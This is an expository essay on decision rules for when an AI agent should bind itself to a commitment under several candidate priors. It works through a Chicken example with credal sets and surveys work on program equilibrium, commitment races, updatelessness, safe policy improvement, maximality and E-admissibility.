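# When should an AI agent bind itself? Commitment rules that hold under every prior in a credal set

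## Commitments, priors and credal sets

In decision theory and the study of bargaining, a commitment is a step taken now that reliably restricts what an agent will do later. People commit themselves by signing contracts or by handing their car keys to a friend before a party. An AI agent might commit itself more thoroughly, by rewriting its own code or by passing a task to another program whose instructions nobody can change. Whether it should do so depends largely on how others will react, which it usually has to guess. An agent that deals with strangers may find several guesses reasonable and have no good reason to prefer one, and a commitment that looks excellent under one guess can look ruinous under another. One cautious rule is to commit only if committing does at least as well as staying free under every reasonable guess, and better under some.

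Under the standard theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how good the agent considers an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) gives the example of a bet that gains $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it stays dry. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 20% and values every dollar equally values the bet at 0.2 × $50 − 0.8 × $4 = $6.80. Declining is worth $0, so the agent takes the bet.

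The 20% depends partly on evidence, such as the clouds, and partly on what the agent believed before it looked up. An agent's prior is the probability distribution it holds before the evidence in question arrives. When a Bayesian agent (one that follows the standard rule for learning) learns E, its new probability for X is the prior probability of X and E together, divided by the prior probability of E. Agents with different priors may stay far apart when they share little evidence, but they tend to end up close to one another when they share plenty.

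### Why binding oneself can pay

It is odd that giving up options should ever help. Against the weather it doesn't: someone who can still decide whether to carry the umbrella is no worse off than someone who has thrown it away. Things change when another party is watching and will adapt. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and would like to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 and no more" convinces nobody. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He really will walk away, and the seller, who can see the bet, may take $16,000 or lose the sale. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".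 (He hit on the idea as a graduate student, Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory and not the book.)

The game of Chicken is a numerical example of the same idea. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. The agent's payoffs below are invented.

| | The other swerves | The other dares |
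|---|---|---|
| The agent dares | 5 | −9 |
| The agent swerves | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the counterpart is either stubborn or responsive. A stubborn counterpart dares whatever the agent does. A responsive one swerves whether the agent makes a firm commitment or stays flexible. Let q be the probability that the counterpart is stubborn.

An agent that binds itself to dare crashes into a stubborn counterpart and beats a responsive one. Call this option firm. Its expected utility is

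(1 − q) × 5 + q × (−9) = 5 − 14q.

An agent that does not commit ends up swerving either way. It gives way to a stubborn counterpart, and with a responsive one it settles for the outcome in which both give way. (The example takes that settlement as given: an unbound agent does not dare at the last moment to turn its 3 into a 5.) Call this option flexible. It is the default, meaning what happens if the agent does not commit, and its expected utility is

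(1 − q) × 3 + q × 1 = 3 − 2q.

The two expected payoffs are equal when 5 − 14q = 3 − 2q, which gives q = 1/6, or about 0.167. Binding is better when q is below this value. In the payoff table, commitment gains 2 against a responsive counterpart (5 instead of 3) and loses 10 against a stubborn one (−9 instead of 1), so responsive counterparts must be more than five times as common as stubborn ones for binding to be better.

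### One prior or several

The decision now depends on q. Suppose the agent has met a thousand counterparts from the same source, and 150 of them dared regardless. It still cannot tell what the next one will do, but it has good reason to set q near 0.15 and can then apply the standard theory. This is uncertainty about an outcome under a known distribution. The economist Daniel Ellsberg used an urn to illustrate uncertainty about the distribution itself. The urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the others are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third. The chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, and calculation cannot narrow that range.

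An AI agent that meets a system from an unfamiliar developer, in a kind of negotiation new to both, is closer to the position of someone betting on blue. It may then hold what the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set, the set of priors that it regards as reasonable and declines to choose among. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) pictures the agent's state of belief as a committee. Each member has a complete and exact set of probabilities, and the members agree on some questions and disagree on others. Every member updates on new evidence in the ordinary way.

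The Chicken example uses two credal sets. The wide set contains every q from 0.05 to 0.40, and the narrow set contains every q from 0.05 to 0.15.

| q | Firm (5 − 14q) | Flexible (3 − 2q) | Gain from committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (lower end of both sets) | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.15 (upper end of the narrow set) | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 1/6 (the crossing) | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.40 (upper end of the wide set) | −0.6 | 2.2 | −2.8 |

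The gain from committing, 2 − 12q, is linear in q, so checking the two ends of a set is enough. The gain is positive when q is below 1/6 and negative when q is above it. The narrow set lies entirely below 1/6, so committing is better under every prior in it. The wide set extends to both sides of 1/6, so committing is better under some of its priors and staying free is better under others.

A credal set does more than round off a probability. Jesse Clifton observes in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that nobody says the chance of rain is 0.50496847, and takes the silliness of that number as a sign that most people already accept some imprecision. A reader replied under the essay that hardly any real decision could depend on the difference between 0.50496847 and 0.5. That seems right about the rain, but in Chicken the imprecision affects the decision, because 0.05 and 0.40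 lie on opposite sides of 1/6 and call for opposite acts. Elga, who ends up rejecting credal sets, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga then asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. The evidence is too unspecific to support an exact number, and more processing power does not seem to help, so a credal set is not just a stopgap until faster computers arrive.

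Suspended judgement also behaves differently from a tie. If an agent is exactly indifferent between two options, even the smallest bonus on one makes the agent prefer it. But if 0.1 is added to the value of firm under every prior in the wide set, firm is still worth 2.7 less than flexible at q = 0.40, so the agent remains undecided.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues for sets of priors. An appendix, written mostly by Clifton, goes through the main general principles that might pick out one prior where the evidence does not. One of these, the principle of indifference, gives equal weight to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one describes the possibilities. If all we know of a factory is that it makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1, equal weight over side lengths gives a probability of 1/2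 that a cube's side is at most 1/2, while equal weight over face areas gives 1/4.

The same problem arises in the Chicken example, where it changes the decision. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over q from 0.05 to 0.40, the average q is 0.225 and the agent should stay flexible. But the same range can be described by saying that one counterpart in n is stubborn, with n between 2.5 and 20. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over n instead, the average q falls to about 0.12 and the agent should commit, even though it is equally ignorant in both cases.

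Occam's razor does a little better by favouring simpler hypotheses, but people who accept it can still disagree about which of two theories is simpler. Solomonoff induction tries to make the idea exact by treating each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the observations and giving more weight to shorter programs. However, a program's length depends on the programming language, and for any finite run of observations there is some contrived language in which an absurd hypothesis has a short program. Even if we exclude contrived languages, several natural ones will probably remain, and with them several priors. Clifton concludes that the principles we would endorse on reflection may well not single out one prior. For an agent that has seen a new counterpart swerve three times, the competing hypotheses might be "it gives way" and "it gives way until the stakes are high", and three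 observations will do little to separate them.

None of this forces an agent to hold a set. The precise Bayesian replies that an agent can always choose one prior, and has to act in any case. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, gives two arguments for a single prior. The first is that the edges of a set are as arbitrary as a single number. If the evidence is too unclear to support 0.5, how can it support the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over the interval from 0.2 to 0.80001? The second is that blurring the edges, by giving some priors in the set more weight than others, leads back to a single prior. Carr argues that those weights are just the agent's own probabilities about which beliefs the evidence supports, so the agent can use them to average the set into one prior.

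DiGiovanni answers that an agent with no ground for choosing among the priors will often have no ground for choosing among weightings of them either, and that the average hides this. An agent forced to name a number may well name 0.12, which makes 0.12 better than other single numbers but not better than suspending judgement.

Carr's objection that the edges of a credal set are arbitrary seems stronger in some cases than in others. Moving the top of the wide set from 0.40 to 0.35 or 0.45 changes nothing, since the set still includes values on both sides of 1/6. But moving the top of the narrow set from 0.15, where every prior favours committing, to 0.17 adds a prior that does not. The agent cannot avoid this problem by admitting every q from 0 to 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a set that wide stays exactly as wide after any evidence short of proof, so the agent would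 never learn anything about its counterpart.

Elga's own objection concerns behaviour. Suppose bet A loses $10 if a claim H is true and wins $15 otherwise, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. An agent whose probabilities for H run from 10% to 80% may regard each bet as optional when it is offered, refuse both, and so miss the sure $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has exact probabilities. According to the encyclopedia, some decision rules for credal sets do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. The example therefore tests decision rules more than it refutes credal sets. These rules include maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin, which disagree about cases like the wide set.

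The dispute over exact priors remains open. A precise Bayesian can fairly say that the −9 already accounts for the danger of an irreversible commitment. But an expected utility calculated from one prior does not show how much the verdict depends on that prior, and someone about to act irrevocably has reason to want to know.

### What could make an AI's commitment credible

So far we have assumed that the firm option is available. In practice, an agent has to make its commitment binding and convince the other side that it is. Even Schelling's bet can fail, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. If the third party accepts, buyer and seller are haggling again.

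An AI agent achieves very little just by saying that it will do something. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses its title phrase for promises that the agent has no way to keep. For example, a chatbot makes an empty commitment when it writes "A colleague will call you back" but has no means of passing on the request. Feasibility is not enough either, because an agent that could keep its word may still change its mind.

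Readable code is the most studied remedy. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that players submit programs to play on their behalf, with each program able to read the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In this setting, the firm option is a very short program that ignores its input and dares, so a counterpart that reads it knows it will dare. But readable code does not determine which player gets to be firm. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium of the ordinary game in which each player has a fixed action remains an equilibrium when constant programs play those actions. If both drivers have the payoffs given above, "always dare" against "always swerve" is therefore an equilibrium whichever driver is the one who dares.

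*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it, and a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. Language models have since made more approaches feasible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models write programs that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it, and in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, a language model interprets strategies written in plain prose. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists two problems that remain: the other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, and the owner may change it after the inspection. The first problem is worse for a large neural network, because someone who has all its weights still cannot simply read off what it will do.

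This is a reason for an AI to commit by delegation. Schelling describes a buyer who acts for a board of directors, with authority to pay at most $16,000, when the board cannot meet again for months. The buyer's private wishes no longer matter to the seller. An AI could similarly hand the negotiation to a successor (a later version, or a separate program that it sets up) with short instructions that both sides can audit, and then give up the power to amend them. The counterpart would have to verify that the successor follows its instructions and that the original system can no longer interfere. Those checks are still demanding, but they look more tractable than predicting the original system's behavior from its weights.

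Greater credibility can harm some agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues on agents that can give up some payoff to simulate one another. Simulation can produce cooperation where distrust was the only obstacle, but it can also leave the parties worse off by making new kinds of threat possible.

### The commitment race

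If the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins a game of chicken, both drivers have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo applies this problem to AI in *The Commitment Races problem*. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation arose. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats whenever resisting would be worse for them, unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, those that commit early can largely control what those that commit later do.

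"Early" here refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, which only roughly tracks clock time. An agent that works out that its counterpart will never yield is in the same position as one that has seen the counterpart throw its steering wheel out of the window, and it has every incentive to swerve. An agent can therefore lose leverage by thinking, which pushes it to bind itself before it has thought very much. In the Chicken example, an agent that binds itself without finding out that its counterpart is stubborn gets −9 when it could have had 1. If it instead takes its time and finds that a responsive counterpart has meanwhile bound itself to dare, it gets 1 when it could have had 5.

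The worst case is that both hurry to commit. Schelling had already described this for two people who bargain by mail, where each offer becomes irrevocable once signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

Kokotajlo argues that a capable agent that foresaw this problem would weigh the value of further thought, but would still commit sooner than is good for the group because it wants to influence others. He also argues that ruinous threats may not be as rare among AIs as they are among people, because people cannot change their own resolve at will, whereas an AI may only need to alter its code, and because some AI bullies would be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is large.

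The argument depends heavily on counterparts that yield to whatever they learn. As more agents join the race, any given counterpart is more likely to have already bound itself. This raises q, and above 1/6 being firm no longer has an advantage. Agents therefore have less reason to join the race as it grows, but this helps only a little, because those that commit earliest have had the least time to notice.

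An updateless agent, the extreme case of early commitment, follows the policy that was best by its prior, even after evidence that would favour another act. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict the agent's behaviour tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100; on tails, he pays it $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½(−$100) + ½($1,000) = $450, so the updateless agent pays. Its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but the prior alone determines which observations may change what it does. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole bunch of commitments at once. In the Chicken example, an updateless agent that must choose between firm and flexible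 with q = 0.05 will dare, even after it learns that its counterpart is stubborn. With q = 0.40 it will swerve. If its beliefs are the whole of the wide set, the rule of following the policy that is best by its prior does not yet determine which it should do.

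## The rule that no prior may count against the commitment

An agent that holds a credal set can still compare two options under each of its priors in turn. This lets us state the cautious rule for commitments exactly. Call it the every-prior rule. Let C be the credal set, u the agent's utility, and E_p the average weighted by a prior p. The agent commits only if

- the lowest value of E_p[u(commit) − u(default)] over all p in C is at least 0, and
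- E_p[u(commit) − u(default)] is greater than 0 for some p in C.

In the Chicken example, firm passes on the narrow set, where its smallest gain over flexible is 0.2, but fails on the wide set, where its smallest gain is −2.8. Gains under other priors in the wide set can't offset that loss.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) comes closest to this rule. It calls a preference objectively rational if the decision maker could defend it to any reasonable person who accepted her utilities, and models this as the preferred option having at least as high an expected utility as the alternative under every prior. One option then ranks strictly above another when it is worse under no prior and better under some. An older version, by the economist Truman Bewley, requires a strictly higher expected utility under every prior. The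 two versions differ only when the options have equal expected utility under some prior. Suppose committing adds 1 to the agent's utility in one state and nothing in the other, and the set includes a prior that gives the first state probability zero. The agent may commit under the 2009 version but not under Bewley's.

### Comparing both options under the same prior

The agent subtracts first and then looks for the worst prior. Finding the worst case of each option first and then subtracting can give a different answer.

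Suppose a mediator guarantees the agent 2.5 if it binds itself to accept the mediator's ruling. Staying flexible is worth between 2.2 and 2.9, depending on which prior in the wide set is used. An agent that follows Gamma-maximin compares worst cases, so it accepts, because 2.5 is better than 2.2. An agent that follows the every-prior rule declines, because at q = 0.05 staying flexible is worth 2.9, which is 0.4 more than the guarantee.

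A much stricter test compares the worst case of the new option with the best case of the old one. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2020) studies this test as a model of people who know the range of results each option can have but cannot work out how both results depend on the same facts. The table applies all three tests to Chicken.

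| Option compared with flexible | Its worst minus flexible's best | Smallest gain under a shared prior | Its worst minus flexible's worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, narrow set | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Firm, wide set | −3.5 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Mediator, wide set | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Flexible itself, wide set | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The middle figure always lies between the other two or equals one of them. Comparing worst against best is flawed because, as the last row shows, it makes flexible appear 0.7 worse than itself. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar comparison for learned policies, measuring how far they fall short of the best possible. A test that evaluates both sides in the same model accepts everything that a test with separate bounds accepts, and can accept policies when the separate bounds certify none.

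The shortcut of checking only the two ends of the range of q generalizes, because the lowest expected gain occurs at an extreme point of the set, meaning a prior that is not a mixture of others in the set (*Finite approximations to coherent choice*, 2012). With three types of counterpart, the extreme points might be the corners of a polygon. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that if one option is at least as good as another under every prior in a set, it remains so when the agent adds mixtures of those priors or discards some of them. A commitment that passes the rule can therefore fail after priors are discarded only if the two options tie under every remaining prior.

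This shortcut assumes that the act does not affect the probabilities of the states. Chicken satisfies the assumption because "stubborn" and "responsive" describe how a counterpart would react to each option. If a commitment can make a responsive counterpart stubborn, each prior needs two values of q, one for each option. The value after committing may be a curved function of the other, so the gain could be positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle. If the agent knows nothing about how the two values are related, it has to pair the highest q after committing with the lowest q otherwise. This compares the worst case of committing with the best case of not committing, and firm's smallest gain on the narrow set falls from 0.2 to 0.

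### Bad priors and bad outcomes

A commitment can pass the every-prior rule and still lead to bad outcomes. Firm passes on the narrow set even though it gets −9 against a stubborn counterpart, where staying flexible gets 1. At q = 0.15, an agent that commits in a hundred encounters should expect to face a stubborn counterpart in fifteen of them. Compared with staying flexible, it loses a total of 150 in those fifteen and gains a total of 170 in the other eighty-five.

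If an agent required an option to be at least as good against each type of counterpart, it would be requiring dominance in every state, and firm could never meet that requirement. Gilboa and colleagues observe that unanimity becomes weak dominance when the set contains every possible prior. So the size of the set largely determines how cautious the rule is. With a single prior, the rule is ordinary expected utility, except that ties go to the default.

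If a best guess might be worthless, a share ε of the weight can be allowed to go to any distribution at all. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) uses credal sets of this kind to study a seller who wants to capture a buyer's entire gain from trade. The seller can do so when ε is small but not when it is large. In Chicken, with a best guess of q = 0.10, the highest q in the set is 0.10 + 0.90ε. Firm passes only if this is at most 1/6, so ε can be no more than about 0.074. Even a one in thirteen chance that the guess is worthless therefore requires the agent to stay flexible.

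### A commitment with an escape clause

The agent might do better with a conditional commitment. It could bind itself to dare unless it receives proof that the other driver has bound itself to dare.

A stubborn counterpart provides the proof, and the agent swerves and gets 1, just as if it had stayed flexible. A responsive counterpart has a choice. It may give way, in which case the agent gets 5, or it may bind itself in reply and so exploit the exception, in which case the agent gets 1. Suppose that five in eight responsive counterparts give way. Against a responsive counterpart, the agent then expects 5/8 × 5 + 3/8 × 1 = 3.5. Its overall expected utility is

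(1 − q) × 3.5 + q × 1 = 3.5 − 2.5q.

| q | Firm | Conditional | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 3.375 | 2.9 |
| 0.13 (firm and conditional cross) | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2.74 |
| 0.15 | 2.9 | 3.125 | 2.7 |
| 0.40 | −0.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Conditional gains 0.5(1 − q) over flexible, which is positive for every q below 1. It therefore passes on the wide set, where firm fails. Both pass on the narrow set, but the rule does not rank them, because firm is better when q is below 0.13 and conditional is better above that. Lopomo and colleagues point out that even a short list of options may contain none that is best under every prior.

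The case for conditional assumes that every prior has five in eight responsive counterparts giving way, and that a stubborn counterpart's proof always reaches the agent. If the share that give way is below one half, conditional is worse than flexible, so adding a single prior with a share of 0.45 would make conditional fail. If a stubborn counterpart's proof fails to arrive with probability e, the agent crashes whenever that happens, and its gain at q = 0.40 falls to 0.3 − 4e. Conditional then fails on the wide set if more than 7.5% of proofs don't arrive. This leaves little room for error, since agents may be unable to inspect all of each other's code.

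Conditional dominates flexible state by state only if we lump together the two kinds of responsive counterpart. Conditional then does as well as flexible against stubborn counterparts and better against responsive ones. If we separate the two kinds, conditional gets 1 and flexible gets 3 against those that exploit the exception. State-by-state dominance can thus depend on how finely we describe the states. The comparison under each prior stays the same, provided the finer priors still agree on the five in eight.

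### Why ask more of a binding act?

The every-prior rule would make an agent far too timid in routine decisions, such as buying stationery. The argument for using it on commitments has three premises: a binding act is hard to reverse, picking one prior out of the set would be arbitrary, and an agent that waits keeps its options open. If all three premises are right, an agent whose priors disagree should wait until they agree rather than give up its freedom based on one arbitrary prior.

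Staying free can also be irreversible, which weakens the appeal to irreversibility. If a responsive counterpart binds itself first, the agent permanently loses its chance of getting 5. Commitments also vary in how hard they are to undo. One might lapse after a day, while another puts a successor in charge under instructions that nobody can amend. The every-prior rule treats the two alike. Echenique and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach in a medical example, where a cautious doctor uses a larger set of theories to judge a new treatment than to judge an established one. An agent could similarly consider more priors when an act would be harder to undo. It should still evaluate both options under each prior, to avoid comparing one option's worst case with the other's best.

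Disagreement among the priors does not by itself favour staying flexible. If the agent has no good reason to settle on q = 0.05, which favours being firm, it has no good reason to settle on q = 0.40 either. Gilboa and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, subjective rationality, under which nobody can convince the decision maker that she is wrong. An agent can meet this standard by picking any prior in the set and maximising expected utility under it, since it will then never contradict a verdict on which all the priors agree.

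They compare the two standards to criminal and civil law. A criminal court acquits unless the case is proven beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court has no obvious default, so it needs a way to decide between the parties even when the evidence is unclear. Binding oneself resembles a conviction if wrongly committing is much worse than wrongly staying free. Wrongly committing is much worse in Chicken, but the payoffs already reflect that, so an extra margin of safety can only be justified by distrust of the probabilities.

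Requiring unanimity has one clear advantage over acting whenever some prior approves. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, contrast Bewley's preferences with "justifiable" ones, for which a single favourable prior is enough. Justifiable preferences can compare any two options, but they can also lead an agent through a series of switches that leaves it worse off under every prior. Suppose an agent with the wide set plans to be conditional. It switches to firm because firm is better at q = 0.05, and then to flexible because flexible is better at q = 0.40. Flexible is worse than its original plan under every prior. An agent that moves only when all its priors approve can never become worse off in this way. Neither can an agent with one fixed prior, so the example is more an argument against switching priors opportunistically than an argument for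 unanimity.

Waiting keeps options open only if the agent can still commit later. In Chicken, an agent that stays flexible gets no later choice and ends up swerving. If it could learn the counterpart's type for free before deciding, its expected payoff would be 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q, which is higher than the payoff from firm at any q above 0, so even an agent with a single prior would wait. An agent counts the same benefit twice if it includes the value of waiting in the default and also demands unanimity because waiting is valuable.

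So the argument is strongest when the default is tolerable, the agent will have another chance to commit, and informative evidence is coming. It is weak in a commitment race. It also does not show that every prior must agree rather than nearly all of them, and requiring unanimity has a drawback if it means the agent never commits.

### What makes the default special

In his theory of choice under uncertainty, Bewley supposed that someone with a set of priors may be unable to rank two options. He added an assumption of inertia, under which the person stays with the status quo unless another option is better according to their incomplete preferences (Ortoleva 2008, *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*). Without this assumption, the choice would be undetermined when the priors disagree.

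Inertia makes an agent's behaviour depend on where it starts. Suppose an agent with the wide set stays flexible because being firm is worse at q = 0.40. A second agent has the same priors and utilities, but its previous version left it bound to dare. Even if it could release itself, it would stay bound, because being flexible is worse at q = 0.05. So one agent stays free and the other stays bound, although both have the same evidence. The same happens on the narrow set if the agent considers conditional and firm one after the other. Either beats flexible, but neither beats the other, so the agent keeps whichever it considered first.

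Ortoleva derives the theory in the opposite direction. He starts with axioms for people who favour what they already have, and shows that they must behave as if they had a set of priors and gave up the status quo only for something better under every one of them. His result does not show that this behaviour is wise. He cites an experiment by Roca and colleagues in which people who started with an ambiguous bet tended to keep it even when they could swap it for an unambiguous one.

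In one version of Ortoleva's model, however, when several options beat the default, the person chooses among them using a single prior from the set. On the narrow set, an agent that picks q = 0.10 prefers firm (3.6 against 3.25), and one that picks q = 0.14 prefers conditional (3.15 against 3.04). This brings back the arbitrariness the rule was supposed to avoid, but less is at stake because both options are better than flexible under every prior.

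### Commitments as gambles

Researchers in imprecise probability reached much the same test by asking which gambles a person would accept. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, trace the idea to Peter Williams. A gamble pays some amount, possibly negative, in each state, and a person finds it desirable if she would commit to accepting whatever it pays. *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* (2025) uses the null gamble, which always pays zero, to represent the status quo. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that, when there is a worst possible option, a theory of desirable gambles is equivalent to a theory of incomplete preferences.

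We can treat a commitment as a gamble in which the agent swaps its default for the commitment. Swapping flexible for firm gains 2 if the counterpart is responsive and loses 10 if it is stubborn. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines a gamble as marginally desirable if its lowest expected value over the credal set is at least zero. This condition is the first half of the every-prior rule. Swapping flexible for conditional gains 0.5 on average against a responsive counterpart and 0 against a stubborn one. *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018) states that any rational person, whatever their beliefs, should accept a gamble that never loses and sometimes wins.

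If two gambles are desirable, taking both is also desirable. An agent can therefore approve commitments one at a time, as long as their payoffs add together, which they don't if being firm with one counterpart changes how the next one behaves. However, two gambles that each fail the test alone can pass it together, as Elga's two bets do by guaranteeing $5. An agent that only considers commitments separately can therefore reject a package that passes the test.

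### Improving on a baseline

Reinforcement learning has a version of the same problem. For example, a hospital might use records from its current treatment policy to train a new one, and want assurance that the new policy is no worse before trying it on patients. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider every model of the environment within a known margin of error. They look for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the current policy, or baseline, across these models. Since the baseline gains zero over itself, the solution is no worse than the baseline in any of them.

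Petrik and colleagues reject the usual practice of comparing a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the old, because it can discard real improvements. They also show that randomising can help. In their example, one action gains 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a positive gain, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected gain of ½ in either model.

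In Chicken, a lottery can pass even if it includes a commitment that fails by itself. An agent with the wide set could bind itself to a lottery with a 9% chance of firm and a 91% chance of conditional. At q = 0.40 the lottery's gain over flexible would be 0.09 × (−2.8) + 0.91 × 0.3 = 0.021, so it passes because the gain from conditional outweighs the loss from firm. The agent should compare the lottery with conditional as well as with the default.

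Guarantees of this kind are hard to compute and need a lot of data. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst model for even one given policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. A popular algorithm deals with limited data by keeping to the baseline wherever the records contain too few examples of an alternative. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this relies on the baseline being safe. They add a shield that rules out actions whose worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state is too high. In most of their tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance.

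The every-prior rule has the same weakness. If the default is worth −5, a commitment worth −4 under every prior will pass. An agent with a dangerous default also needs an absolute standard.

The general form of the guarantee that Galesloot and colleagues describe also lets the new policy be worse than the baseline by up to a fixed slack. This would make the every-prior rule less sensitive to the edge of the set. If the narrow set extended to q = 0.17, firm's smallest gain would be −0.04, so firm would pass with a slack of 0.05. But that slack only moves the cutoff from about 0.167 to 0.171.

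Recent work applies the same idea more widely. *SNPL* (2025) returns the baseline if no candidate passes its safety tests. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) concerns language models that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Its selection rule allows more than one answer only if a cautious statistical estimate of the improvement is above zero. Most guarantees have covered small problems with fixed data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) limits how far each update can move the policy, which extends the guarantees to neural networks that keep learning. Its algorithm matched or exceeded strong competitors on a standard set of Atari games.

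These successes do not transfer directly to commitments between strangers. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, enough data shrinks the uncertainty until caution no longer reduces performance, but an agent may meet a new kind of counterpart only once. A learned policy that performs badly can usually be replaced, unlike a binding commitment. A counterpart in Chicken may also read the agent's commitment and respond to it, whereas publishing a treatment policy does not change the course of a patient's illness.

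*Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) studies commitments to another party. The agent promises to reach some state, such as having freed up a shared tool, by a deadline, and must keep the promise with at least a stated probability in every environment it might be in. This requirement protects whoever relies on the promise, while the every-prior rule protects the agent that makes it, and a promise can satisfy either one and fail the other.

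## Maximality and E-admissibility

The every-prior rule compares each commitment with the default. But a capable agent could write many commitments, with different triggers, exits and expiry dates, and it needs to compare them with each other too. Two established rules for agents with credal sets do this. Like the every-prior rule, they compare expected utilities prior by prior, but they treat the default as just another option.

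Maximality permits an option unless one single alternative has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. E-admissibility permits an option if at least one prior in the set makes it best among all the options. The formal definitions in De Bock's *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) make the difference easy to see. In the notation used above, an option a is

- maximal if, for every alternative b, there is some p in C with E_p[u(a)] ≥ E_p[u(b)], and
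- E-admissible if there is some p in C with E_p[u(a)] ≥ E_p[u(b)] for every alternative b.

The two definitions differ only in the order of "for every alternative" and "there is some p". An E-admissible option does at least as well as every alternative under a single prior, while a maximal option may need a different prior for each alternative.

Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility in 1974 (the E stands for "expectation"), though the statistician I. J. Good had anticipated it in 1952. Maximality in this form comes mainly from Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. Walley also excluded any option for which some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, call the rule "Sen/Walley" because the economist Amartya Sen had studied the same idea for incomplete rankings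 in general.

In Sen's *Reason and Justice* (2016), an option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot work out which is better. It cannot identify either as optimal, but both are maximal, and Sen thinks reason plainly requires it to eat from one or the other. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) adds that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. The driver in Chicken is in that position because not committing is also a choice.

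### Permission to commit

Suppose that an agent with the wide set can only be firm or flexible. Each is better under some priors, so both rules permit either one, whereas the every-prior rule requires the agent to stay flexible. An agent that treats permission as enough reason to act might therefore bind itself to dare, although the loss is 2.8 under some of its own priors.

The every-prior rule can also permit an option that the other two rule out. For example, a weaker version of the conditional commitment, worth 3.2 − 2.2q, passes the every-prior rule because it beats flexible at every q in the wide set. But the original conditional commitment beats this version at every q, so maximality and E-admissibility both rule it out. The every-prior rule is a test of whether the agent has good enough reason to leave the default, while the other two determine which options it should discard.

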